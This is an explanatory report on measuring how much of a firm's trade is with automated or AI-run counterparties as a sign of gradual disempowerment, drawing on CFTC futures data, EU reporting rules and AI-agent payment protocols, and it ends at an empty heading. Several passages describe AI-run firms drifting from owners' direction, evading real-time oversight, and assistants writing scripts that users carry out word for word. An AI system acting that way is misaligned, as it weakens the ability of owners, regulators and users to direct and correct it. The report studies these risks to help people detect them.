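# Measuring a firm's trade with AI-run counterparties as a sign of drift from human direction

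## What the indicator measures

The automated-counterparty share is the fraction of a firm's transactions in which software made the other side's decision and no person chose that transaction. A counterparty is the other side of a deal, such as a supplier, customer or lender. Software has bought and sold by fixed rules for decades, for instance to restock warehouses automatically. More recently, AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act for a person or organization, have begun to look for and pay for goods. A further step is the AI-run firm, in which AI systems make the ordinary business decisions, whoever owns it.

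People who want to measure a firm's trade with AI-run counterparties are mostly looking for drift, an organization's gradual movement away from what the people entitled to direct it want. According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, discussed in a later section, people could lose their influence over the economy this way without any AI system rebelling. If that were happening, AI-run firms might trade more and more with each other, but they might also do so if the only change were the automation of routine business. The question is whether an outsider could measure the share of such trade, and whether a high share would favour either explanation.

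The best evidence of drift would come from inside the firm and show who made a decision, why, and whether the owners could have reversed it. Outsiders rarely see this evidence, but they have a better chance of seeing whom the firm deals with, because every transaction leaves a record with someone else. Suppliers and banks, for example, keep records of orders and payments. Some markets also require a tag on each order showing whether a person or a program placed it.

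These records describe automation among a firm's counterparties, so they are only indirect evidence of who directs the firm itself. A family bakery that sells most of its bread to supermarket ordering systems has a high share of trade with automated counterparties, but the family still runs the bakery. A claim that AI-run firms are trading with each other therefore needs information about both parties to each transaction.

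### The formula

Take one firm over a fixed period. For each counterparty j, let vⱼ be the total value of the firm's transactions with it, and let the marker aⱼ equal 1 if that counterparty is automated and 0 if a person chose. The share by value is then

A = Σⱼ (vⱼ × aⱼ) / Σⱼ vⱼ

Replacing vⱼ with the number of transactions gives the share by number. Strictly, the marker applies to individual transactions, because the same company may let a script buy its printer paper but have people decide whether to buy an office building. Where the records allow only one marker per counterparty, aⱼ can be the fraction of that counterparty's dealings with the firm that software decided.

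A firm's share of trade with AI-run counterparties can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by the number of transactions or by their value. In one month, a manufacturer might place 950 small orders, averaging $40, with suppliers whose software accepts them automatically, and sign 50 negotiated contracts averaging $20,000. Its share would be 95% by number but under 4% by value, since the small orders total $38,000 out of $1,038,000. A bakery might make 3,000 counter sales at $8 each and fill four supermarket orders of $30,000 each, all placed by a reordering system. Its share would be about 0.1% by number and 83% by value.

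The choice between the share by number and the share by value depends on what one is worried about, and both have weaknesses. A program can split one $10,000 purchase into 500 orders of $20, which raises the share by number although the trade is otherwise the same. Splitting doesn't affect the share by value, but a single large contract can dominate it.

The indicator also depends on whether wages count as spending. Suppose a firm spends $6 million on supplies, $4.5 million of it with automated counterparties, and another $4 million on wages. The automated share of its spending is 75% if wages are excluded and 45% if they are included. One argument for including them when measuring drift is that employees are one of the ways people influence what a firm does. If wages are excluded, a firm with a large staff can have the same share as a firm with no staff.

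### Three kinds of automated counterparty

A marker of 1 can cover at least three different things. The simplest is a fixed script, such as a hospital stock system that orders 200 boxes of gloves whenever the shelf falls below 50. A person chose both numbers and the supplier, so the script is carrying out a human decision. It can go wrong, for instance if demand changes and nobody revises the threshold, but it has no discretion to pursue anything else.

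An AI agent shopping for a person may choose the shop, the brand and the price, but the person still uses what it buys or returns it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents that search, negotiate and transact in digital marketplaces on behalf of human principals. They treat demand for such agents as derived demand, meaning that people want the agent for what it gets them, and they say people weigh the quality of its decisions against the effort it saves.

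The AI running such a firm has discretion over what to produce, whom to deal with and how to spend the revenue. Much of what the firm buys goes into further production, so there is often no consumer to complain. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, discusses roughly this sort of firm, which it calls an A-corp and which has human owners. It considers the objection that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment by leaving AIs in control of much of the economy. It replies partly that the returns from automating human labour will flow somewhere in any case, and also that owners will not be inclined to let a firm's assets serve an AI's private goals. But owners can prevent this only to the extent that they can tell how the assets are being used. An owner who looks only at the dividend would notice a shortfall, but would probably miss a slow change in what the firm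 makes and for whom.

Only trade with AI-run firms bears directly on drift, and a single tag for all automated counterparties hides how much of the total that trade makes up. For example, two wholesalers could have the same automated-counterparty share, 70% of sales, but different mixes of counterparties. At the first, scripts might account for 50 percentage points, shopping agents for 15 and AI-run firms for 5. At the second, scripts might account for 5, shopping agents for 15 and AI-run firms for 50.

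### Correcting for size

A rise in the share of a firm's trade that is with AI-run firms would prove little. If the share also counted firms that only use software for purchasing, it would climb from near zero to near one if every firm in an industry handed its purchasing to software over five years, even if they all kept the same suppliers, products and owners. A share that counted only AI-run firms would still rise for everyone as those firms did more of the buying, including for firms with no preference for such customers.

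A better test is whether AI-run firms trade with each other more than their size predicts. The usual baseline is random mixing, in which every seller sells to each buyer in proportion to that buyer's total purchases. The table shows an invented economy with $100 of purchases; the figures in brackets are what random mixing would produce.

| | AI-run buyers | Other buyers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
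| AI-run sellers | 10 (4) | 10 (16) | 20 |
| Other sellers | 10 (16) | 70 (64) | 80 |
| Total purchases | 20 | 80 | 100 |

AI-run firms make 20% of all purchases here (p) but 50% of purchases from AI-run sellers (q). The ratio q/p is 2.5, so these firms trade among themselves 2.5 times as much as they would if buyers and sellers were matched at random. A trading cluster is a group whose members trade with each other more than the group's size alone would predict.

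The ratio's maximum falls as AI-run firms' share of purchases grows. Since q cannot exceed 100%, q/p cannot exceed 1/p, which is 5 when AI-run firms make 20% of purchases and 1.25 when they make 80%. Suppose their share of purchases grew from 20% to 80% while q rose from 50% to 100%, so that by the end they sold only to each other. The ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and an analyst could mistake the fall for growing integration with the rest of the economy.

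One way around this is to divide the excess, q − p, by the largest excess possible, 1 − p. For the figures in the table, the result is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. It is 1 when AI-run firms sell only to each other, whatever their size.

Random mixing is also a crude baseline because it ignores what firms need to buy. Suppose the AI-run sellers in the table sell only computing services, and AI-run firms make half of all computing purchases. Half of those sellers' revenue would then come from other AI-run firms simply because of the product. The ratio would still be 2.5 when measured against the whole economy, but it would be 1 among buyers of computing, which means no excess remains once the product is taken into account. The comparison should therefore be made within a product category where the records permit.

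### Two readings of a dense cluster

If a cluster remains after these corrections, the decoupling reading is that human buyers, owners and authorities are losing control over trade among AI-run firms. A firm whose customers are mostly AI-run does not have to please a human buyer directly, and it passes on to its suppliers requirements that no person set. Its owners depend on accounts that software prepares. Regulators have trouble keeping up because, as *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) observes in its study of digital markets where AI agents trade with one another, such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible. Human control can weaken in these ways without any single firm doing something its owners would object to. The cluster grows because trading inside it is profitable, and as each firm joins, demands from other AI-run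 firms drive a little more of the economy.

On the efficient-automation reading, the same cluster is a cheap way of doing routine business. Search, negotiation and communication cost least when software handles them at both ends, so firms with automated purchasing have good reason to seek out firms with automated sales. Ten transactions between AI-run firms may lie between a copper mine and a kettle, but whether any of them were worth making still depends on a person's decision to buy the kettle. Owners collect the profits and can sell the firm or change its instructions. *Virtual Agent Economies* also observes that a market of AI agents may never be fully sealed off from the human economy, at least if it is to have any value. On this view, the important measure is final demand (purchases for use, chiefly by households), and the number of automated steps before it is a detail of production.

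The disagreement is about permeability, which *Virtual Agent Economies* uses to mean how much events inside the agents' markets can influence the outside, and how much outside events can influence those markets. Influence can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. A cluster could badly disrupt the human economy while hardly responding to it, or respond closely to what people want while posing little danger to them. A cluster is decoupled when the outside fails to influence it. Counting who trades with whom does not measure influence in either direction.

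### Whether measures of AI use track disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that measures of AI adoption mostly fail to separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power that matters, and many would be glad to have the work done for them. This objection applies to the automated-counterparty share and to many other proposed measures.

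This objection applies to many existing indicators. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society to monitor gradual disempowerment. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses AI investment, adoption by firms, robotic capital, the energy demand of computing and shifts in the labour market to argue that economic action is being redistributed across people, software agents and robots. It describes this evidence as diagnostic and makes no causal claim about jobs or inequality. But all five indicators could rise just as fast in an economy that people firmly controlled, so a rise in them would not show that human direction was weakening. People who work on the subject know this problem well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists distinguishing AI that augments human capabilities from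 AI that displaces human influence as its first research priority for gradual disempowerment.

The LessWrong post proposes to supplement adoption measures with other evidence, beginning with interviews of people who use AI in a given sector. It also considers formal definitions of power, but warns that a remote control for the universe gives you little power if you don't know what the buttons do. Another sign of disempowerment would be a decline in people's ability to predict what a system will do. For an AI-run firm, one could ask the owners to forecast next quarter's main suppliers and products and see how far off they were.

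Self-report is another suggested measure, and there is some evidence on how far to trust it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for disempowering patterns in real conversations with AI assistants, not at how much people use them. It found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to carry out word for word. Anthropic, an AI developer, reports in its summary of the research that users tended to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably in the moment, but poorly where they seemed to have acted on the output. Survey answers may therefore depend on when people are asked. Verbatim scripts also complicate the counterparty share. When a person places an order exactly as an AI system drafted it, the marker is 0 because a person formally chose the transaction.

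The post suggests checking whether people are rubber-stamping AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Suppose a firm's purchasing manager must approve every order its software proposes, and an auditor slips in 30 orders at ten times last month's price. A manager who stops 28 of them is really reviewing the orders, but if the manager stops only two, the firm's trading partners should probably count the firm as automated, even if its written procedures require human approval.

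According to a reply beneath the post, such tests would catch many failures but miss others. Planted errors tend to be ones that someone expected and could easily specify. The tests also leave out institutional incentives, which can make people unwilling to respond because they fear liability, or slow to respond to a failure that someone has correctly identified. The purchasing manager might spot every inflated price and still not cancel the order for fear of breaching a supply contract.

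Most of these additions also need the firm's cooperation, and the point of watching counterparties was that outsiders could do it without the firm's help. An auditor or a regulator with legal powers might combine the additions with the counterparty data. Anyone else has to work from trading records, and can calculate the share of trade with AI-run counterparties only where those records show which orders came from software.

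## US futures markets, where orders are marked automated or manual

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something, such as corn, copper or a basket of shares, at an agreed price on a later date. The largest US futures exchange group requires every electronic order to be marked to show whether a person or a program submitted it. In 2019, two researchers at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, published a count of how much trading had a program on both sides, one side or neither. The count is an official measure of trade between automated counterparties, but it covers whole markets rather than single firms.

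### How the tag works

Tag 1028, a field in the standard electronic message that carries an order, marks the order as manual or automated. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and three other exchanges, has required the tag since June 2011 on orders to Globex, its electronic trading platform. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), a notice to traders, gives the value as Y for a manual order and N for an automated one. Newer connections use 1 and 0, and according to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, a technical guide, the system rejects any other value.

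Under CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), an order is automated if software either generates it or routes it without human intervention. Suppose a trader decides to buy 500 crude oil contracts and types that into a program, which splits the purchase into 50 orders of ten and sends them over the afternoon. All 50 are automated, even though a person chose what to buy and how much. An order is manual only if a person enters it directly and the whole order goes to the exchange at once.

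The tag therefore covers more than the automated counterparties defined earlier. It has only two values, so it also can't distinguish fixed scripts from AI agents. An order that a trader copies from an AI model's recommendation counts as manual.

Traders tag their own orders as automated or manual. The clearing firm that guarantees a customer's trades has to explain the requirement and check that the customer fills in the field correctly. CME Group also requires clearing firms to keep an audit trail for at least five years. A team that runs an automated system may send only automated orders under the team's identifier, and each manual order must identify the person who entered it. These rules help an auditor check the tag, since the tag alone doesn't show whether it is correct.

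ICE Futures U.S., a rival exchange, later adopted the tag and has required it since October 3, 2022. Its *Tag 1028 (“Manual Order Indicator”) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives nearly the same definitions. The exchange does not reject an order that lacks the tag, but may investigate. It also exempts quotes sent in bulk, which usually come from market-making programs, so a count based on the tag could miss some automated trading there.

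### What the CFTC researchers counted

Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, used CME transaction data from November 2012 to October 2018. Most of their tables compare the two years to October 2016 with the two years to October 2018. They first set aside trades made outside the electronic platform, which were pit trades and large, privately arranged trades. They then classed each side of every remaining trade as automated or manual. They measured volume in contracts, so a trade of 100 contracts counts 100 times as much as a trade of one.

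The automated share of trading volume rose in every major product group. It went from 54.1% to 67.6% in metals, from 57.5% to 66.5% in energy, from 48.5% to 55.5% in agricultural products, from 66.8% to 71.2% in interest-rate futures and from 71.6% to 73.7% in share-index futures. Foreign exchange, already the most automated group, rose least, from 82.7% to 84.4%.

These are shares of the *sides* of trades, and they can differ a good deal from the share of trades that involve a program. In the Japanese yen contract in 2016–18, programs accounted for 88.6% of sides, but 97.1% of volume had a program on at least one side and 80.0% had one on both. The CFTC (2015) reported that almost 80% of foreign exchange volume had a program on at least one side in roughly the two years to October 2014. That figure was probably a share of sides, because the share of volume with a program on at least one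 side was above 94% in the euro, yen and pound contracts over the following two years.

The table gives the breakdown for seven contracts, as percentages of each contract's volume. Arrows show the change from 2014–16 to 2016–18. The last column applies the size correction described earlier to the 2016–18 data. It gives the share of automated traders' electronic volume that was with other automated traders, with the share expected under random mixing in brackets.

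| Contract | Both sides automated | One side automated | Neither side automated | Automated traders' volume with each other (random mixing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 77.7 → 80.0 | 18.8 → 17.1 | 2.9 → 2.3 | 90.3 (89.1) |
| S&P 500 share index | 50.6 → 55.3 | 39.3 → 35.1 | 9.9 → 8.9 | 75.9 (73.4) |
| Nasdaq 100 share index | 60.1 → 54.4 | 33.9 → 39.1 | 5.2 → 5.8 | 73.6 (74.5) |
| Copper | 31.7 → 52.2 | 42.9 → 36.0 | 19.8 → 10.7 | 74.4 (71.0) |
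| Crude oil | 38.1 → 49.9 | 44.5 → 39.0 | 14.2 → 9.0 | 71.9 (70.9) |
| Live cattle | 22.1 → 37.0 | 47.9 → 46.7 | 27.5 → 16.0 | 61.3 (60.5) |
| Corn | 23.1 → 29.0 | 45.1 → 46.9 | 27.1 → 20.4 | 55.3 (54.5) |

The last column follows from the others. If B is the share of volume with both sides automated, M the share with one and N the share with neither, then automated traders are on 2B + M sides, and on 2B of them they face another automated trader. So

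q = 2B / (2B + M)

and the random-mixing figure is the automated share of all electronic sides,

p = (2B + M) / 2(B + M + N).

For copper in 2016–18, q is 104.4/140.4, or 74.4%, and p is 140.4/197.8, or 71.0%.

In all seven contracts, the share of volume traded between programs is within four percentage points of what random mixing would produce. In copper, that share rose from 31.7% to 52.2%, mostly because programs were doing more of the trading. Random mixing would have raised it from about 30% to about 50%, so the rise is little evidence that programs had become more likely to trade with each other than chance would predict.

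Part of the small remaining excess arises because automation is more common in some types of trade than others. Traders can buy or sell a single contract outright or trade a spread, for example by buying the June contract and selling the September one. In S&P 500 futures, Haynes and Roberts found that 77% of outright volume was automated but only 32% of spread volume, and outright orders did not match with spread orders. Among outright trades alone, automated traders did 77.5% of their volume with each other, compared with 77.0% under random mixing. This gap is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the contract as a whole.

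The likely reason is that a program on an exchange does not choose whom it trades with. The exchange matches a buyer to whoever has a suitable order waiting. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality* (Coughlan and Orlov, 2022) describes the electronic markets as largely anonymous, whereas brokers in the pits often knew each other and took that into account. Most firms do choose their suppliers and customers, so the same correction could give a very different result for them. Still, the futures figures show that a market can reach 80% machine-to-machine trade with hardly any trading cluster in it.

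### The contract that moved the other way

The Nasdaq 100 contract was the only one of the 19 products in the breakdown where the automated share fell. Trade between programs went from 60.1% to 54.4% of volume, and trade between a program and a person from 33.9% to 39.1%. Haynes and Roberts date the shift to the first half of 2017 but do not explain it. Total volume grew over the same period from 134 million to 176 million contracts, so trade between programs rose from about 81 million contracts to about 96 million, but its share fell because trade involving people grew faster.

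In both S&P 500 and crude oil futures, trade between programs was higher on average in 2016–18 than in 2014–16, but it declined noticeably during the later period. The automated share also dips regularly as contracts near expiry, because traders who want to keep their positions have to move them to a later month, and more of that trading is manual. An analyst who compared an ordinary week with an expiry week might mistake this routine dip for a lasting fall in automation.

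### Middlemen, volatility and control

Much of the trade between programs comes from middlemen who hold a position very briefly. In S&P 500 futures in 2016–18, automated purchases and sales that cancelled out within a minute made up about 65% of large traders' volume, compared with 1.3% for manual ones. Haynes and Roberts define large traders as accounts with at least 0.5% of a day's volume.

Passing a contract through a chain of programs can raise the machine-to-machine share without removing the people at either end. Suppose a farmer sells a wheat contract by hand to a market-making program, which sells it to a second program, which sells it to a third. The third sells it to a miller who is also trading by hand. Two of the four trades are between programs, so the share is 50%, although the wheat price still depends on a farmer and a miller who both wanted to trade. With five programs in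 the chain, the share would be 67%. This example fits the efficient-automation reading, but nobody can tell from the published shares how many chains begin and end with people.

In a companion study, also from 2019, CFTC staff examined 30 contracts and found no rise in end-of-day volatility to match the rise in automated orders. They warned that they had not studied price moves within the day. That is a serious gap, since a market can plunge and recover before the close, as share-index futures largely did in the Flash Crash of 2010.

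Coughlan and Orlov, two CFTC economists, looked more closely at trading within the day. They studied nine contracts from January 2012 to August 2021 and found that when high-frequency traders had a larger share of volume, trading costs were lower and individual trades moved prices less. When those traders were more aggressive, accepting other people's offers instead of posting their own, costs were higher and trades moved prices more. On balance, they judged high-frequency trading to be good for the market. These findings don't bear directly on drift, because prices can be calm and trading cheap even when a firm's owners have little idea what its programs are doing.

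### No newer count

No official count of this kind seems to include data from after October 2018. The CFTC's *Research Papers* list shows the 2019 paper as an update of versions from March 2015 and March 2017, so a series published every two years appears to have ended in 2019. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025) reports that 99% of leading financial firms in derivatives markets had deployed AI in some form as of 2023, but it gives no share of trades. The 99% figure measures adoption, so it has the weakness described earlier.

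Coughlan and Orlov come closest to updating these figures, though they classed accounts by behaviour rather than by the automated or manual tag. They counted an account as high-frequency if it did more than 0.25% of a year's volume, ended the day with an inventory below 20% of its trading volume and never held an inventory above 30% of that volume during the day. Between 2012 and 2020, these accounts' share of volume rose from 29.1% to 53.9% in crude oil, from 20.6% to 48.1% in gold and from 8.0% to 23.9% in corn, but fell from 57.0% to 46.2% in euro futures.

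These numbers can't extend the earlier series because a program that holds positions overnight doesn't qualify as high-frequency, however automated it is, and the paper does not report how often two high-frequency accounts traded with each other. All of the data also predate the recent AI agents. The tag could show whether automated trading has grown since those agents arrived, but not how much of the growth they caused.

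### Why the regulator could count and the public cannot

The CFTC's researchers had data that is rarely available elsewhere. Each contract they studied trades on a single exchange group, so they did not have to combine several incomplete records. The exchange made the tag compulsory, so the count does not depend on voluntary disclosure. US futures exchanges also send the regulator a record of every completed trade, including the accounts on each side. By contrast, records of a manufacturer's purchases are spread across hundreds of suppliers, few of which record whether a person placed the order.

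By combining the account records with the tag, the CFTC could in principle calculate the automated-counterparty share of every firm in the market. Outsiders will not see the result, because Section 8(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act restricts what the agency can publish. Staff presentations such as the CFTC's *The Retail Influence* (2021) carry a notice that they contain nothing that would separately disclose any person's transactions or positions.

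The closest public data to a firm-by-firm breakdown is a split by size of trader. In crude oil, automated trading by large accounts rose from 42.1% to 53.8% of all volume between the two periods, even though the number of accounts that Haynes and Roberts classed as large on at least one day fell from 388 to 293. Only the exchange and the regulator know which firms these were and whether they mostly traded with one another.

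### The proposal to look inside trading firms

The tag and the account records show that a program traded and for whom, but not what the program was meant to do or whether anyone at the firm had checked it. The CFTC tried to fill some of this gap with Regulation Automated Trading, a rule it proposed in December 2015.

Many high-frequency firms trade only their own money, and the CFTC noted that some accounted for large volumes without being registered with it. The proposal would have made certain automated traders register and meet standards for developing, testing and monitoring their algorithms. It would also have required trading firms, their brokers and exchanges to put controls on orders. The most disputed part would have let the agency obtain firms' source code without a subpoena.

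Exchanges, trade associations and others objected to the registration requirement, the source-code provisions and the detailed controls. The CFTC published a softer version in November 2016, with controls at two levels, but critics still found it too prescriptive and not worth its cost. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop the whole plan. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected extra registration and access to source code without a subpoena. The agency's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the plan assumed automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading and would have fixed in regulation a list of controls drawn up in 2015.

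In its place the commissioners put forward three broad principles for exchanges. An exchange would have to set rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. These principles apply equally to automated and manual orders. Tag 1028 survived because it is the exchanges' own requirement, so the regulator can still count automated orders but has no routine way to inspect the programs that send them. How much this hinders the detection of drift is debatable. Source code might reveal what a fixed script will do, but it would reveal much less about a system built on a trained AI model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its training.

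### European reports that name the algorithm

European rules require more detail about each decision. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its companion regulation MiFIR, investment firms report their transactions to a regulator. Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, whose current text has been in force since January 3, 2018, requires the firm to identify, in field 57 of the report, the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. The UK's copy of the rule, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires a separate designation for each set of code or trading strategy.

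The European rules also require reports to identify the person or algorithm responsible for executing a trade, which removes an ambiguity in the American tag. If a trader decides to buy 500 contracts and leaves the rest to a program, a European report would name the trader for the decision and the algorithm for the execution, while the US exchange would record only 50 automated orders. Because the identifiers are meant to be consistent, a regulator could also follow one algorithm over several months and see whether its trading partners were changing.

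*Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), from the EU's markets authority, ESMA, proposed no changes to the technical standard that contains the rule. The rule is now part of another review, in which ESMA proposed in July 2026 to give certain fields of that standard lower priority. This would discourage national regulators from acting when firms fill in those fields wrongly, according to *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters.

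As in the United States, the individual reports go to the authorities and not to the public. A more important limitation for AI-run firms is that an investment firm has to name the algorithm only when the firm itself makes the decision, either for its own account or under a mandate to manage a client's money. If an AI-run airline decided to hedge its fuel costs and sent the order through a broker, the broker's report would identify the airline as the client, but field 57 would not show that software had made the decision.

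## Card and shopping protocols that identify AI agents

No exchange requires online shoppers to mark their orders as manual or automated. Since 2025, however, card networks and technology companies have been developing ways for AI agents to identify themselves, mainly so that shops can admit real customers' agents while blocking fraudsters' bots. An agent identity protocol is a technical standard that an AI agent uses to show who it is or whom it acts for. An agent payment protocol is a standard that it uses to pay or to prove that it is authorized to pay. Together, these protocols could supply some of the markers that ordinary business records lack.

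So far, these protocols identify the software that does the buying, and often the customer too. They don't show who directs a firm that buys this way, and none has a field that records whether the seller is AI-run.

To see who ends up with which record, suppose a café owner tells a shopping agent to buy a particular coffee grinder once it costs less than $400. The agent signs its web requests, its developer has registered it with Visa, and it uses AP2, a protocol that Google created, to prove that it has authority to pay. A real purchase might use only one of these systems.

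### The first web request

A website usually receives little information about an automated visitor beyond an IP address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and a line of text naming the browser, which anyone can fake. Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 1 version, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

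The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes the address, so the shop can fetch the keys and check the signature. The signature covers the site the agent is visiting and expires, preferably within 24 hours.

When the café's agent looks up the grinder, the shop's log can therefore show the page, the time and the web address where the agent's key is published. A shop can also leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers relay traffic between many websites and their visitors. That company can then read the request too.

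A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator can abandon its address and start under a new one. Meunier and Major define the "user" behind an agent as a person or another system, so a café owner's agent and an AI-run coffee roaster's agent can send equally valid signatures.

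A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would add a public file with the agent's name, contact details and purpose. One field separates requests that a user started from autonomous scanning, which seems close to the distinction needed to measure the automated-counterparty share. But the field is optional, the operator fills it in, and the "user" who started a request may be another program.

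### What Visa and Mastercard add

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes the two systems for Cloudflare, which worked on them with the card networks. Developers must register their agents, and each network keeps a directory of its registered agents' keys. An agent's signature carries one tag when the agent is browsing and another when it is paying. The signature also includes a single-use code, so that a thief can't reuse a copied request.

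The paying tag is the closest thing in online shopping to the tag on futures orders. It shows that an agent took part in the checkout, but not whether a person chose the purchase. The agent would use the paying tag even if the café owner had reviewed and approved its final cart.

Anyone counting these tags would also have to allow for differences between versions. The September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth requires every signature to carry the general tag "web-bot-auth" and lets websites discard signatures that carry a different one. Lohe and Allen describe the card networks' tags as "agent-browser-auth" and "agent-payer-auth". A program that counted only the general tag would miss agents using the card networks' tags, and those agents are the most likely to be shopping.

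The shop may also learn about the customer. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lets an agent pass on an email address, a phone number, a loyalty number or a reference to a card account that the shop already has on file, if the customer consents. Mastercard has a similar feature that lets the shop recognize the customer from an identity token. The grinder shop might therefore learn that the agent belongs to someone who bought coffee filters there in March.

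These details go to the shop and to any company that checks signatures for it. Visa keeps the list of agents it has approved, but approving an agent doesn't mean approving the firms that use it. Thousands of businesses could use the same approved agent, some with a human purchasing manager and others without one.

### The signed mandates

AP2 covers a later step, the agent's authority to pay. *AP2*, Google's documentation for version 0.2, treats every AI agent as a potential attacker, because someone might trick even a well-made one. The protocol therefore limits what an agent can buy and leaves identifying the agent to other systems, such as Web Bot Auth.

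The limits take the form of mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the amount and the card and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, meaning that it sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it authorizes one particular purchase. The café's purchase would go like this:

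1. The agent drafts the conditions: one grinder of the chosen model, from either of two shops, for at most $400.
2. The owner reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model involved, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the two open mandates, which include the agent's public key.
3. Nine days later, one of the shops cuts its price to $389. The agent fills a cart there, and the shop signs a record of the goods, the price and its own name.
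4. The agent signs the two closed mandates with its own key and attaches the open ones.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a token that stands in for the card number.
6. The shop checks that the cart meets the owner's conditions and starts the payment. The shop and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

If the owner had been available on the ninth day, the trusted surface could have shown them the final cart and signed the closed mandates directly. A shop can also require this by rejecting the agent's mandate and asking for the user. So the number of purchases agents complete alone depends partly on how cautious shops are.

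Unlike most business records, open mandates show how much an agent was free to decide. The café's agent could choose only the shop and the day. Another mandate might allow monthly purchases from several shops for a year, within a total budget of $1,000. Someone with a firm's open mandates could see whether its agents were following narrow orders or making most of the decisions themselves.

Few people could see all of this, however, because AP2 bars an agent from revealing more of the mandate than a given check requires, so the shop need not learn which other shops the owner would have accepted. The trusted surface can also add decoys to make the hidden options hard to count.

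AP2 also divides the records of each purchase into two sets. The agent and the shop may hold the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, while the agent, the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor may hold the Payment Mandate and its receipt. A shared code lets an investigator match the two sets in a dispute. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets no minimum period for keeping these records.

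### Whether the card issuer knows

The café owner's bank, which issued the card, has to approve the $389 payment. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an earlier front page for the project, described the original design, in which the Payment Mandate was meant to signal to the card network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether a person was present. PayPal described the same design, with the mandate sent alongside the request for approval.

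Version 0.2 is less definite because its closed Payment Mandate has no field for an agent's involvement or a person's presence. It has fields for the shop, the amount and the card, and optional ones for dates and risk data. Anyone who receives the whole set of mandates can still work out whether a person approved the final cart. A person did if the closed mandate came straight from a trusted surface, but not if the agent signed it and attached an open mandate.

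But the issuer may not receive them. According to the documentation, the Payment Mandate "may" go to the network and the issuer, and the request for approval "may" include signals that an agent was present. A bank could therefore learn both facts about the grinder, or see only an ordinary card payment to a kitchen shop. The network might know more than the bank, since *AP2* also mentions special payment tokens for agents' purchases. After the bank approves the payment, the money moves between the banks as in any other card purchase.

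Evidence that a person was present can also be indirect. AP2 allows the company that supplies the agent to run the trusted surface and sign for the user with its own key. The shop and the bank then rely on the company's assurance that a person approved the mandate.

These rules may change again. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure login. Kaushik, the group's chief technology officer, writes that the alliance has also received Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. A future version could again require a signal to the issuer, which would make purchases by agents much easier to count.

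### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, at first for purchases inside ChatGPT. A participating shop provides an interface that lets an AI assistant open, change and complete an order. The assistant sends the buyer's name, contact details and delivery address, and a payment token that works only at that shop and only up to a set amount.

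This protocol needs a tag less because its interface is built for AI agents, so a shop can count the orders that arrive through it. In the original version, though, the user confirmed each purchase in the chat, so a person had chosen the transaction and the shop was not trading with an automated counterparty. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa is working to make its own protocol compatible with this one.

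The table compares what the five protocols record. For the Agentic Commerce Protocol it describes the original version.

| Protocol | Does it mark the buyer as an agent? | Does it name the person or firm behind it? | What does it record about the seller? | Who holds the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, as automated software, if the operator chooses to sign | No, only a web address for the agent's keys | The site visited | The website and any company that checks signatures for it |
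| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Yes, and whether it is browsing or paying | It can pass on customer details, with consent | The site visited | The shop and any company that checks signatures for it; Visa lists approved agents |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Yes, and whether it is browsing or paying | It can pass on a token that identifies the customer | The site visited | The shop and any company that checks signatures for it; Mastercard lists registered agents |
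| AP2, version 0.2 | Not in a field of its own, but the signatures show whether an agent closed the purchase alone | Not by name; the signature leads to a card credential or to the agent's supplier | An identifier, a name and sometimes a website | The agent and the shop for the goods; the agent and the payment companies for the payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes, because only agents use the interface | Yes, the buyer's name and contact details | The shop and its offer | The assistant's operator, the shop and the payment company |

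### Who directs the buying firm

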